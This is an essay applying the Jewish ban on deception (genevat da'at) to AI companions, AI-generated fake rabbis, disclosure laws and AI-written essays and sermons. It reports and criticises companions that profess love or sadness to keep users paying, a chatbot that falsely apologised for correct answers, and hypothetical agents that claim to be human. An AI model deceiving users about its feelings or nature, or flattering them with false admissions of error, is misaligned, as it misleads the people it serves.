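Falk's objection helps distinguish a chatbot's courtesies from its declarations of love. A chatbot that says "I'm sorry to hear that" and then helps the user write a difficult letter gives him something like the dinner, but one that says "I love you" offers him only the love. A companion that professes love several times within minutes is also doing what Falk called pressing.

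The defence also has a commercial weakness, because few users would pay to hear "I love you" if they took it as a formality, like "Dear Sir" at the top of a letter.

An AI's apology can mislead. In *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, the Israeli rabbi and philosopher Michael Avraham discusses another rabbi who asked a chatbot why a famous kabbalist had opponents. Whenever the rabbi asked for evidence, the chatbot apologised for its serious error and thanked him for correcting it. The rabbi told his audience not to rely on such a tool. But Avraham points out that the chatbot's answers had been right, because the question was what the opponents believed, not whether they were correct. The chatbot's show of remorse had persuaded the rabbi that it had made mistakes.

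### The comfort is for the user's benefit

The philosopher Hasselberger quotes a user who says an AI companion "fills in some too quiet corners" of a solitary life in the city. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which companions relieved loneliness by making people feel heard. A company could compare this with the empty flask, which a host may offer a guest to honour him.

The translation from the Freehof Institute, a centre for progressive halakhah, makes the comparison stronger. In it, the exception covers all of Rabbi Meir's cases, not only the flask, as long as the host means to honour his guest. On that reading, even an insincere dinner invitation might be allowed.

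The exception still doesn't suit AI companions well. Dafyomi.co.il summarises it as honouring a guest in front of others, but a private chat has no audience. In Sefaria's translation, the host with the flask does respect his guest, so the guest is wrong only about the oil, whereas a user who hears "I care about you" may be wrong about the caring. And a companion that says it would "feel sad" if he didn't subscribe is asking for his money, unlike the hosts in the Talmud.

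An AI companion can usually comfort people without falsely claiming to share their feelings. Luria thinks it can give emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes", which adds little beyond suggesting that the AI has had similar days.

A harder case is a lonely man who believes his AI companion loves him and would be miserable if he learned otherwise. Rava's silence towards Mar Zutra suggests that the companion need not interrupt a good conversation to correct him. But Rava had not caused Mar Zutra's mistake. If the companion has been telling the man that it loves him, the company can't use that excuse. The company should at least stop the declarations and have the companion answer truthfully if he asks.

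### Self-deception need not be wrong

The philosopher Emilia Kaczmarek defends users more directly. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, she imagines a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot but lets its declarations of adoration make him feel attractive and less lonely. Her journal article, *Self-Deception in Human–AI Emotional Relations*, treats this as self-deception, in which a person's desires bias his beliefs.

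Kaczmarek thinks people have a duty to try not to be wrong about themselves and the world, because false beliefs can lead them to harm others and because honesty with oneself is valuable in itself. But other duties can outweigh this one, and how much blame a person deserves depends on his abilities, his reasons and the consequences. So a man may tell himself that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but that doesn't entitle him to say the same to a lonely stranger. The University of Warsaw's *Romance with an illusion* (2025) contrasts her position with Robert Sparrow's. He considers simulated relationships morally deplorable, however enjoyable, because they rest on an illusion.

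Kaczmarek is persuasive about the user, but the user's innocence doesn't excuse the company. The neighbour in Rabbi Meir's example does nothing wrong by enjoying the invitation, but the host is still guilty. Kaczmarek calls a chatbot deceptive if its simulated emotions are designed to sell a premium version or extract personal data, even when the user knows it is a bot. Replika's remark about subscribing seems to be an example.

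She is more lenient than genevat da'at towards a companion with no such hidden purpose. She would call it deceptive only in a weak sense, and prefers to reserve "robotic deception" for clear violations of social norms. Rabbi Meir's rules forbid conduct that many people would tolerate, such as inviting a neighbour while hoping he will decline. On Meiri's account, a companion that leads a user to think it adores him misrepresents itself even if the company makes no money from it.

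*Personal AI, deception, and the problem of emotional bubbles* is also stricter than Kaczmarek. It argues that AI companions deceive users about having emotions at all, and that systems that learn to mirror a particular user's emotional language and attitudes deceive him further. He may think he has found someone who independently feels as he does, when the system has copied his feelings.

None of this rules out fiction. If a user sets up a romance with a vampire and knows he is playing, the AI's line "I have loved you for three hundred years" deceives him no more than an actor's would. The University of Warsaw's article notes that nobody yet knows how many users are playing and how many have deceived themselves.

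### What Jewish writers have said about companions

Jewish writers have objected to AI companions mainly on grounds other than deception. Jewish Vues' *AI Companions* accepts that they may console isolated people but raises the concern that they will replace human relationships and draw affection away from a husband or wife. The essay uses rabbinic debates about women who slept with demons to consider whether intimacy with a robot could be adultery. It concludes that most authorities would probably treat the robot as an object, so the act would not be adultery, though it might break other prohibitions.

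A second essay, Jewish Vues' *AI Personality and Halachic Ethics*, is about character and warns that a sarcastic chatbot may make its users sarcastic. Maimonides advised keeping company with the righteous because people pick up the habits of those around them.

In *Judaism challenges us to say ‘Here I am’ to someone*, a Religion News Service column, a rabbi writes that an AI can't truthfully say *hineini* ("Here I am"), Abraham's answer when God called him, because there is nobody there to be responsible for anything. The column also draws on the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between meeting another person as a "Thou" and using a thing as an "it". It describes love between a user and an AI as an "it" relationship disguised as a "Thou" relationship. AI and Faith's podcast *Artificial Love*, with the rabbi Harris Bor and the scholar Marina Zilbergerts, discusses how to tell genuine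 care from an imitation.

None of the three articles mentions genevat da'at, so applying the ban to AI companions means extending the Talmud's cases by analogy rather than reporting a published ruling. A rabbi ruling on the question might object that Rabbi Meir was protecting people from false friends, and that a user who knows he is talking to software isn't looking for a friend in that sense.

### Does the chatbot feel anything?

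Most of the argument so far rests on the assumption that chatbots have no feelings. Avraham thinks it "unlikely that pieces of metal have feelings". He treats understanding separately, since a person can understand that he was wrong and apologise without any pangs of conscience. He also doubts that machines understand anything.

Avraham also argues that a machine can't lie, because a liar thinks one thing and says another, whereas a machine only prints the result of its computation. If a programmer tells it to replace one answer with another, the replacement becomes the result. This argument seems to depend on his view that human choices are more than physical processes, and people who think brains compute too won't accept the contrast. Kaczmarek, by contrast, writes that AI can deliberately deceive users to complete a task. But even if Avraham is right, a company can create a false impression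 with a machine that can't lie, just as a visitor can with a jug of water.

Others treat the question of feelings as unsettled. The column for Religion News Service quotes the rabbi Marc Katz, who asks whether an AI can know what it is saying, or want or yearn for anything. A University of Warsaw project page lists a 2024 talk in which Kaczmarek compared the risks of attributing too much and too little moral status to AI. Anthropic uses the phrase "model welfare", and Polskie Radio reports criticism that this can sound like a claim that its systems have feelings. Researchers can study whether a system has feelings without claiming that it does, but the critics are right that users may not notice the difference.

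This uncertainty doesn't justify "I missed you". An ordinary companion app runs its model only when there is a message to write, so nothing was running that could have missed the user while they were away. The words are also poor evidence of feeling, because a model could learn to write them whether or not it feels anything. A company can train its companion to be affectionate to everybody, and a commentator quoted by Polskie Radio notes that training data now includes examples of chatbots simulating suffering, which a model could imitate.

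A confident denial can also mislead. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted by The Monitor Magazine, wants non-sentient systems to deny that they are conscious or have feelings. This is good advice for a system that everyone agrees is non-sentient. But if a company's researchers think there is a small chance that its model feels something, a model that says "I have no feelings, and that is certain" gives users a false impression of what the company knows. The denial also suits the company, because it discourages questions about how the company treats the model.

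Avraham could reply that expressing doubt misleads people more than denial does. A lonely user who hears that the question is open may take it as a hesitant yes. This real danger affects how the chatbot should answer. It can begin with what isn't in doubt, such as that it is warm to everyone and didn't think about the user while he was away, and then briefly mention the larger uncertainty.

### Phrases that pass and fail

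| Situation | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| The user returns after a week. | "I missed you so much." | "Welcome back. How did the exam go?" |
| He describes a terrible day at work. | "I have days like that too." | "That sounds exhausting. What happened after the meeting?" |
| He says good night. | "Don't go, I'll be lonely." | "Good night. I hope you sleep well." |
| He wants to cancel his subscription. | "I'd be heartbroken." | "You can cancel in the settings, and you'll have access until the 30th." |
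| He asks, "Do you love me?" | "More than anyone." | "I can't honestly tell you that. I'm an AI, and I'm made to be warm with everyone. But I'm happy to keep talking about what's on your mind." |
| He asks whether it has feelings. | "I definitely do", or "Certainly not." | "I don't have good evidence that I do. People disagree about whether an AI could." |
| He has asked it to play a lover in a story, and then asks whether it means what it says. | "Every word, my darling." | "That was my character speaking. Shall we go on with the story?" |

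Some of the passing phrases express a little conventional feeling. "I hope you sleep well" is close to the recorded apology, and "I'm happy to keep talking" mainly means that the user can continue. Falk's limit applies to these phrases too. If the companion said in every message how happy it was, the user might reasonably start to believe it.

The answer to "Do you love me?" is the most likely to hurt, so the companion should give it sensitively. Torah In Motion's *Chulin 94* gives similar advice about the host with the sold barrel, who has to tell his guest the truth but should avoid insulting him. If the user has just mentioned that his wife died in March, the companion should answer his question in a sentence and then ask about her.

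## May an AI pass as a human being?

On 29 December 2025, somebody launched Instagram and TikTok accounts for "Rabbi Menachem Goldberg", a Hasidic teacher with a long beard and a black hat. He had 100,000 followers (JNS, *Many appear duped by AI 'rabbi' with 100,000 social-media followers*), about 40,000 of them on TikTok (Jesus.ch, *Beliebter Tiktok-Rabbiner stellt sich als KI-Figur heraus*). He talked about faith, abundance and success in what looked like a New York synagogue. His website described him as a Brooklyn rabbi who had spent "over 40 years" studying and teaching how Jewish wisdom leads to prosperity, and had helped thousands of people. He sold two guides, "The Five Pillars" for $9.99 and "Rabbi's Blueprint" for $19.99.

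Rabbi Goldberg is an AI-generated character. In January 2026 a journalist at the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported that viewers had begun to doubt him. Searches of rabbinic directories and public records found nobody who matched him, and the sales site did not clearly identify who was behind it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Most of the clues were recognizable only to people who knew something about Judaism. A Torah scroll lay open and unattended on a desk, which Jews consider disrespectful. The synagogue had several arks, some with nonsensical Hebrew on them, and wall hangings that looked secular or Christian. Goldberg said "God" where a Haredi rabbi would normally say "Hashem", and he rarely cited a verse or a commentator. He also said that the Torah forbids putting a stumbling block before "another", whereas the verse says "the blind".

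Goldberg lost many of his TikTok followers after the exposure, but his Instagram following kept growing, Israel National News reported. Some users said they still found the videos helpful.

### Four false impressions

People who followed Goldberg were wrong about more than whether he was human.

| What followers believed | What led them to believe it | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| He is human | A face, a voice, gestures and a name | Software generated all of them |
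| He is learned | The title "rabbi" and 40 years of study | No such rabbi studied anything, and the videos were mostly platitudes |
| He is accountable | A named teacher in a named place | Buyers could not tell who was selling to them |
| He is pious | The beard, the hat, the synagogue and the scroll | There was nobody to be pious, and whoever made the videos didn't know how Jews treat a Torah scroll |

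If a human actor had read the same scripts in the same hat, followers would still have been wrong about everything except that he was human. But if a learned rabbi who dislikes cameras wrote his own lessons and had an AI character deliver them, followers would be wrong only about whose face they were looking at.

The claim to learning is closest to the Talmud's commercial cases. A buyer pays $19.99 for advice that he thinks rests on a lifetime of study, much as the customer in the Talmud pays for leather that he thinks came from a slaughtered animal. The Bach forbade selling misdescribed leather even at a fair price, so it would not excuse the seller if followers who still found the videos helpful said the advice was worth the money. If a scholar must correct people who honour him for more learning than he has, the seller also could not accept his followers' reverence in silence.

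Tzohar, an Israeli rabbinical organisation with an ethics centre, was mainly concerned about accountability. Yuval Cherlow, who heads the centre, and Yaron Moshkovitz, who directs its AI research institute, said in a joint comment that technology has "no identity, responsibility, or authority" and can't issue binding rulings. Tzohar pointed out that viewers expect a rabbi to answer for what he tells them. If a real rabbi in Brooklyn gives ruinous financial advice, his victims can confront him, complain to his congregation or take him to a rabbinical court, whereas Goldberg's customers had only a website.

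Tzohar asked for clear labels on AI content. Gil Student, a rabbi who directs Jewish media at the Orthodox Union and is helping to develop its AI tool for Torah study, went further. He told JNS that AI requires "transparency and responsibility", and that Jewish tradition requires a responsible person to review and approve any book, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Such a review would address the second and third false impressions. A named reviewer could have caught the misquoted verse, and if he missed it, buyers would have known who was responsible.

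Piety is harder to fit into the working test because it is not something the seller gives or does for anyone, but it affects how far people trust him on other subjects. A Religion News Service article in America Magazine describes Yang Mun, an AI-generated Buddhist monk with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. In one video, Mun told people with back and hip pain to drink coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, objected that people associate a monk's robes with truthfulness and kindness, and that Mun was using this trust to sell products.

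The same article describes two AI teachers whose makers were more open. In 2024 the website Catholic Answers introduced "Father Justin", an AI character dressed as a priest. At least one user made a confession to it and received what sounded like absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a priest can give. Catholic Answers then dropped the title "Father". Shaykh AI, a chatbot based on the teachings of a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, told a user, "I am not a human being or a spiritual authority myself." Father Justin needed the disclaimer about spiritual authority, because a user can know that he is talking to software and still think that it has a priest's powers.

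Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, told the same reporter that he did not object to AI teachers of Judaism as long as viewers knew they were AIs. This is reasonable, provided viewers also know where the teaching comes from. An AI trained on Jewish texts may know more of them than most rabbis, but "forty years of study" would still falsely describe how it learned them.

### Rabbis who "confess"

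Goldberg's victims were his own followers, but other AI rabbis have also harmed Jews who never watched them. In March 2026 the Combat Antisemitism Movement (CAM), a US-based campaign group, identified 12 AI-generated "rabbis" on Instagram with 2.1 million followers between them. Jewish Insider's *New report highlights fake AI rabbis spreading antisemitism on Instagram* (2026) reported that the largest, "Rabbi Goldman", had 1.4 million. In one video he sat in a luxury aeroplane and claimed that Jews use empty private jets to avoid tax. His videos also advertised a $9 guide called "How to Make and Invest Money Like the Jews".

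Instagram's owner, Meta, did not explain why the account went offline a few days later. Replacements had already appeared, two of them with 18,500 and 10,000 followers, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account 'Rabbi Goldman' after backlash* (2026). CAM published two more reports in May:

- Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI-Generated "Rabbi" Accounts on TikTok Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026) lists 49 accounts with more than 950,000 followers.
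- Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI-Generated "Rabbi" Accounts on YouTube Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026) lists 63 channels with 526,000 subscribers and 30.7 million views. One channel, "Solomon Blackstone", accounts for almost a third of the views.

CAM concluded that a single coordinated network runs these accounts on all three platforms. Its best evidence is that "Rabbi Stirberg" advertises the same online shop on TikTok and YouTube. This suggests that one seller controls both Stirberg accounts, but not that he controls the others. The shared scripts and visual templates could also come from sellers copying a profitable format. The format was still in use in August, when *La frode dei finti rabbini generati con l'IA* (Pilo, 2026) counted more than twenty such accounts in several languages.

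Whoever runs them, these accounts depend on viewers believing that the speaker is a rabbi. Many viewers will recognise an old slander if an anonymous stranger says that Jews cheat on their taxes, but the same claim sounds like a confession when it seems to come from a rabbi. CAM warns that viewers can then tell critics that Jews have admitted it themselves.

The viewers are the victims of genevat da'at here, since they hold the false belief. The Jews whom the videos slander are not deceived, but the videos wrong them under other prohibitions, such as those on slander. One act can do both wrongs, as when Absalom misled people who had lawsuits and the damage fell mostly on David. A test that counts only what the deceived person loses would miss most of the harm in Goldman's videos, because a viewer who enjoys them and never buys the guide loses very little.

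### Is silence enough?

Goldberg's makers invented a face, a name, a home and a career for him, rather than just staying silent about what he was. Even if only a lie breaks the rule, as Rashi reads it, this biography would break it.

Many AI systems are a harder case because they do not claim to be human. Suppose a landlord's AI agent emails a tenant, "The plumber can come on Tuesday at ten. Does that suit you?" The email has no photograph and is signed with the name of the building. The tenant assumes that a person wrote it, because until recently people wrote almost all such messages.

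On Tosafot's reading, silence is enough to break the rule here, as it was for the host with the barrel, because the tenant assumes his correspondent is human and has no reason to suspect otherwise. This assumption will become less reasonable as more people use AI agents for their correspondence. Rav Pappa accepted the mixing of wine once buyers knew about the practice, and people may likewise one day stop expecting an email about plumbing to be written by a person.

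But someone can know that a practice exists without knowing whether it applies to him, like the customer who knows that butchers soak meat. In its guidance on the EU's AI law, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission likewise warns that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

So an act is not necessary, but it makes the case against the company much stronger. If the landlord's agent signs as "Karen from the office", with a photograph, the company can no longer say that the tenant should have known.

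### A name, an "um" and a denial

A human name on a customer-service bot is not deceptive by itself. Siri and Claude are also people's names, and few users think a person is answering. How a company presents the bot matters more. A shop might call its bot Emma, give it a photograph of a smiling woman, and have it write, "I've just asked my manager, and I'm afraid we can't refund this." The customer thinks two people have considered his case. He may be grateful to Emma for trying, and he may give up a $60 refund he would have pursued if he had known that software had applied a rule. If the bot instead begins, "I'm Emma, the shop's AI assistant", and says that the returns policy excludes the item, the name does no harm.

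The word "assistant" alone would not be enough for people to know they are dealing with AI, because human assistants exist. The Commission lists it among the signals that are too vague for this purpose. It also gives a helpdesk chatbot as an example of a system whose users may think a person is replying.

A voice agent asserts nothing by pausing or saying "um", so a rule against lying would not apply. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, an early report on what it calls "counterfeit people", lists "um", "uh" and pauses among features that make a system seem to think like a human. The effect is similar to that of the visitor's nearly empty wine jug, which misleads the mourner by its sound.

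A company might reply that pauses make a call more comfortable, and that callers would think the line had gone dead if they heard nothing while the system looked something up. That is a fair point about pauses, but "one moment" or a soft tone would also show that the call is still connected. The rules on decorating goods suggest that an "um" is acceptable if the agent has said at the start of the call that it is an AI, because the "um" then hides nothing, like the fringes on a new cloak. Without that announcement, it helps hide that the agent is an AI, more like the paint on an old pot.

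The denial is the easiest of the three to judge. If a caller asks, "Am I speaking to a real person?" and the agent says yes, it lies, which both kinds of honesty norm forbid. Genevat da'at also forbids answers that mislead without lying. "I'm Emma, and I'm here to help" is true enough, but a caller who has just asked will probably take it as a yes. This resembles the gift-giver's evasive answer about the price. The Commission expects developers to design systems that disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that a person is confused about it.

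A company that lets businesses put their own names and characters on its model can let a shop call the model Emma and have it speak only about shoes. But it should not let the shop instruct the model to tell customers that it is human.

### Can people tell the difference?

Experiments suggest that most people can't easily recognise an AI. If they could, those who failed to might be said to mislead themselves. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time.

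That figure comes from a version that Jones and Bergen had told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without those instructions, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human only 36% of the time. The difference matters for genevat da'at because it means that much of the deception came from the character. A company that writes such a character for its chatbot can't blame the resulting mistakes on its customers' carelessness.

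People are not much better at recognizing AI voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played listeners recordings of real people and AI copies of their voices. Listeners thought a copy and its original were the same person about 80% of the time. They identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

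Both studies used systems that are now out of date. People may be worse at detecting current ones, although they have had more practice since. The participants also knew that some of what they read or heard was artificial, whereas a tenant who gets an email about a plumber isn't looking for signs of AI.

### What the law requires

Several governments now require companies to disclose their use of AI. The main European rules, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. American rules vary by state.

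| Law | When people must be told | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1), on AI that interacts with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| EU, Article 50(4), on deepfakes | When they first see or hear the deepfake | August 2026 |
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | When someone uses a bot online to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | July 2019 |
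| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | When a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human; users known to be minors also get a reminder every three hours | January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues | November 2025 |

Article 50 also requires developers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. The EU gave developers of systems already on the market extra time to comply with this rule, but that period ended on 2 December 2026. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

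The rule on interactive AI would not cover Goldberg's videos, because viewers can't interact with them. The rule on deepfakes probably would, because the Commission interprets it to include people who could plausibly exist, such as a bearded rabbi in Brooklyn. It also covers sellers outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet. But the duty to label falls only on people who use AI professionally, which would include someone who regularly earns money from the videos. It also does not apply to content made before August 2026, so the original Goldberg videos need no label.

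California's bot law looks like a better match, since Goldberg was selling something, but it defines a bot as an automated account where a person is responsible for few or none of the posts. If a person chose and uploaded each Goldberg video, he could argue that the account wasn't a bot. The two companion laws would not apply, because nobody could have a conversation with Goldberg.

### Where a label is not enough

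Even if every Goldberg video had been labeled "AI-generated", a viewer could reasonably have thought that a real Rabbi Goldberg had used AI to make it, as many real people do. (Whether a real rabbi must disclose that AI wrote his sermon is a separate question.) The label would not have corrected the impression that he was real, and it would not have addressed his 40 years of study or the undisclosed seller. To satisfy the ban on genevat da'at, the account would have had to say something like "Rabbi Goldberg is a fictional character. No rabbi has checked this advice", take down the biography, and say who was selling the guides.

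The Commission asks for more than a label in one case, when an AI agent deals with other people. It wants the agent to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The tenant would then know that the agent works for his landlord, which probably matters more to him than whether a machine wrote the email. If he thought the email came from an independent repair service, he might mention that he was planning to move out.

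In other respects, genevat da'at is less demanding than these laws. A woman who has used an AI companion for a year and knows it is an AI has no false belief to correct, but New York still requires a reminder every three hours. A rabbi applying the ban would see no need for the reminder unless she had started to forget, though a legislator might want it for other reasons, such as interrupting a very long session.

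The laws also protect people whom Joseph Karo's rule might not. Suppose a bank's telephone line uses a flat, robotic voice, and an elderly customer thinks he is talking to a person. Under Karo's rule, the bank could say that he should have known better. The Commission allows that defence only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the voice is an AI, and it expects less of audiences that include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Levine took a similar approach to advertising for children, so a rabbi could reach the same result, but only by extending Karo's rule.

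The legal rule is the more practical place for a company to start, because a bank can't find out what each caller believes, but it can easily add a one-sentence disclosure at the beginning of the call. After that disclosure, the agent can still say that it has "spoken to a colleague" or "been doing this for years", and the caller may believe it.

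## Must AI authorship be disclosed?

Rabbi Feivel Strauss used AI to make poems for his prayer group in Palm Beach, including some for the Kaddish, the prayer that mourners recite. He asked the Reform rabbis' responsa committee whether he could take credit for the poems or had to say he had made them with AI. The prompts and themes were his own, and he doubted that anyone without a sophisticated understanding of Judaism could have produced the same work.

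The committee answered in CCAR responsum 5784.2, numbered for the Jewish year 5784 (2023–24). It compared the poems to a house, whose owner may say "I built this house" when he means that he told a contractor what he wanted. The committee decided that for most users, including Strauss, AI is the contractor rather than the hammer, producing something they could in theory have made themselves with more skill or effort.

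The comparison could also support Strauss. The homeowner misleads hardly anyone, because people know that few owners lay their own bricks. The committee's case depends on its next claim, that a congregation understands the "author" of a poem to be the person who wrote the words. Strauss might call the poems original, but his congregants would "almost certainly" not use the word that way. The committee cited no evidence about congregants, though its guess is reasonable.

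It ruled that Strauss may acknowledge his own contribution but may not hide the AI's. It suggested "I created this poem using AI" or "Written by AI with input from Rabbi Ploni" (Ploni is the Hebrew equivalent of John Doe). The second wording is better because a rabbi who wrote a poem himself and asked AI for one rhyme could also use the first.

The committee named two prohibitions, genevat da'at and wronging people with words. The second fits less well, since congregants may just enjoy the poems. It would fit if a mourner found comfort in a Kaddish poem because she thought her rabbi had written it, then learned that he hadn't. The committee limited its answer to "the current moment" because people's assumptions about AI were changing quickly.

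### Ownership and credit

Gil Student, the Orthodox rabbi who wants a responsible person to approve every book, reached a similar conclusion from copyright. In Jewish Vues' *AI, Copyright and Halachah*, he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic give users whatever rights the companies have in the output. Halakhists disagree about whether Jewish law has its own copyright or only requires people to obey the law of the land. On either view, a user who puts their own name on the text takes nothing from the company.

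He might still deceive his readers. Student quotes Nachum Menashe Weisfish, who wrote a book on copyright in Jewish law. According to Weisfish, if someone lets others repeat his ideas without naming him, they aren't stealing from him. But they must not give the impression that the ideas are their own, because nobody may accept honour for knowledge he doesn't have.

Chaim Sofer, a nineteenth-century Hungarian rabbi, thought it improper to quote an insight into the Torah in the name of a non-Orthodox scholar. But he did not let the speaker take credit for it either, and thought the speaker should say that he heard it from someone else. By this reasoning, a rabbi who reads out an AI's poem need not say which model wrote it, as long as he makes clear that he did not write it himself.

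Student has changed his mind about whether users also owe the AI thanks. In *Can AI Do Your Homework?*, from early 2023, he wrote that authors don't thank their word processors. In the later article, he cites a rabbinic story in which Moses refrains from striking the Nile because it had protected him as a baby, and concludes that people should be grateful even to objects. He also cites Aaron Levine, who thought that a writer who finds a source through another book must credit that book, even after checking the original. If that applies to AI, writers would have to acknowledge its help with research too. But this is a duty of gratitude, and readers who aren't told about that help may not have a false belief.

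### Ghostwriters

Student has ghostwritten articles for well-known rabbis. The articles presented the rabbis' own ideas, and the rabbis reviewed and approved them. He thinks this deceives nobody, because readers understand that busy public figures hire people to help with the wording. He does not excuse a pupil who hands in somebody else's essay or a writer who sells another person's work as his own.

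This exception depends on what readers assume, and a ghostwriter has a motive to think they already know about the ghostwriting. Some readers of a famous rabbi's column surely believe that he wrote every sentence. Student's argument is most convincing when readers mainly want the rabbi's opinion, since the article gives them that. It is less convincing for a poem, because people admire a poet largely for his choice of words. It also wouldn't cover a rabbi who got his ideas, and not just his wording, from the AI.

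Student and the Reform committee belong to different movements, but both answer this question by asking what the audience thinks it is getting. Student concludes that users should generally disclose AI-generated text unless prevailing norms suggest otherwise.

### Exams and wages

The nearest older rulings are about cheating at school. In 1980, newspapers reported cheating on the Regents, New York's compulsory high-school exams, and some yeshiva students had allegedly leaked the questions. Moshe Feinstein responded by ruling against cheating (*Iggerot Moshe*, Choshen Mishpat 2:30). *Unpacking the Iggerot* (Kurtz, 2025) lists the four offences Feinstein identified: breaking the law of the land, genevat da'at, theft and lying. Feinstein also rejected the excuse that cheating left students more time to study Torah, which he attributed to laziness.

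*The Ethics of Cheating* (1987), an article written for a Jewish school, explains that Feinstein applied genevat da'at more widely than the classic definition, which covers people who pretend to do someone a favour or to think highly of him. A student who cheats instead gives his teacher a false impression of his own achievements, as does a student who hands in an essay that AI wrote.

Feinstein then argued that the deception can lead to theft of money. Employers often want people who did well at school, so a graduate with false grades may get a job and wages he would not otherwise have got. According to J. David Bleich's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, Menasheh Klein, another Orthodox authority, similarly argued that an employer who paid for competence the graduate lacked could sue to recover the money.

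Genevat da'at alone gives the victim no such claim. Suppose a firm pays honours graduates $62,000 a year and others $58,000. If a graduate got her honours by handing in AI-written essays and can't work at the level those honours imply, Klein's reasoning would let the firm recover at least the extra $4,000 a year. If she has since learned to do the job well, the firm's loss is harder to identify. Feinstein's argument might still apply to her, because the firm hired her on the basis of false grades.

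Shmuel Wosner, a leading Haredi authority in Israel, condemned cheating without mentioning wages. In the summer of 2000 he wrote to the head of a girls' seminary in Tel Aviv, whose critics thought it was mean to stop pupils from cheating as they usually did (*Shevet HaLevi* 10:163). He was astonished that anybody could be in doubt. Wosner cited Shmuel's rule and the biblical commands against lying, and added that cheating accustoms people to deceit. These reasons apply even to an essay whose mark no employer will see.

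### Asking the teacher

Neria Guttel, an Israeli rabbi and professor, quotes both rulings in a Hebrew essay about AI in religious education. He asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude whether Jewish law lets a student hand in work that AI wrote, and found their answers embarrassingly vague. When he pressed ChatGPT for sources, it cited a chapter of the Shulchan Arukh about property rescued from bandits.

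For comparison, Guttel reprinted an answer he had given in 2017 to a single mother who wrote students' papers for a living. He told her that there was nothing wrong with it if the lecturer or the institution accepted this way of working, but that nothing could justify it otherwise. Somebody had to ask them openly, because the student and the writer both had an interest in the answer and so couldn't rely on a guess. Guttel considers AI "more of the same".

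Under this test, the person who might be deceived decides what counts as deception, a considerable advantage over Student's appeal to norms. Guttel doesn't expect teachers to ban all use of AI. He regards it as a legitimate tool for finding and organising information, sharpening questions, editing and improving style, and says that examiners who ignore this possibility are unfit for their profession. He objects when someone else does most of the work and the student only polishes it.

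He also told the woman that she was an accomplice. She might have broken the ban on stumbling blocks too, although he conceded that her clients could perhaps have found another writer. An AI company could make the same defence to the stumbling-block charge, since a student refused by one chatbot can use another, but not to the charge of being an accomplice. The woman had advised her clients on how to make the papers look more like their own work, and a company that promises essays no teacher can detect offers much the same service.

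A chatbot asked to write an essay often can't tell what the teacher allows. But if the student says the teacher has banned AI and asks for a few spelling mistakes to make the essay look human, a chatbot that complies is knowingly helping to deceive the teacher.

### Two lenient rabbis

Guttel also reports a ruling he plainly disliked. In March 2014 a woman asked Avraham Yosef, the chief rabbi of Holon, about a friend who had obtained someone else's completed university assignment and wanted her to reword it so that the lecturer wouldn't notice. Yosef replied that this was permitted and an act of kindness, especially if the friend knew the material well. Sharon reports in *Rabbi rules copying work in university is permitted in Jewish law* that a group of religious students called the copying "morally corrupt".

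In the version Guttel quotes, the woman thought the lecturer probably knew his students recycled old work, because he set the same assignment every year. If he knew and didn't mind, the copying would pass Guttel's test. But then the friend would have had no reason to disguise it. Yosef's remark about knowing the material is a better defence, since the grade might then accurately reflect what she knew, though it would still give a false impression of the work she had done.

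Michael Avraham, who doubts that machines can lie, was also lenient in a 2024 exchange, *Doing an Academic Paper for a Student*. A man asked whether he could write a compulsory paper on Judaism for his wife, who was studying science. Avraham saw no prohibition, because the requirement was "just a whim of the university" and nobody would be harmed. He thought it would be more problematic if the paper counted towards her average, because that might disadvantage other students.

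Avraham's answer makes sense if genevat da'at is wrong because it causes harm. It is hard to reconcile with the ruling that doctors may not alter harmless details in case reports, or with the Bach's ruling on leather sold at a fair price. The university would believe that the wife had written a paper on Judaism, and would therefore give her credit towards her degree.

### Joshua Franklin's sermon

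Around the end of 2022, Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in the Hamptons, near New York, preached a sermon written by ChatGPT about Joseph's forgiveness of his brothers. Miller recalls in *Can AI replace rabbis?* that Franklin revealed this only at the end. But The Forward's *The rise of the robo-rabbi?* reports that he warned his listeners at the start that the sermon was plagiarised and challenged them to guess who wrote it. They gasped at the answer. *ChatGPT is coming for religion* (Crary, 2023) reports that several applauded, and that Franklin told them he was "deathly afraid" because he had expected AI to replace truck drivers before rabbis.

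Franklin's sermon was probably not genevat da'at, largely because he had warned his listeners that it wasn't his, so they could not credit him with it. Most of them probably assumed that another person had written it, since plagiarists usually copy other people. But they knew this was a guessing game, and the mistake lasted only until the end of the sermon.

Two similar experiments came without a warning. Miriam Lorie, an Orthodox scholar in Britain, describes one in Jewish News' *Is your rabbi's sermon written by AI?*. A rabbi stopped halfway through his sermon, announced that AI had written everything so far, and spent the second half assessing the first. His listeners briefly gave him credit for the words, but he corrected them before they could thank him, like a host who mentions that the barrel has already been sold while he is pouring the wine.

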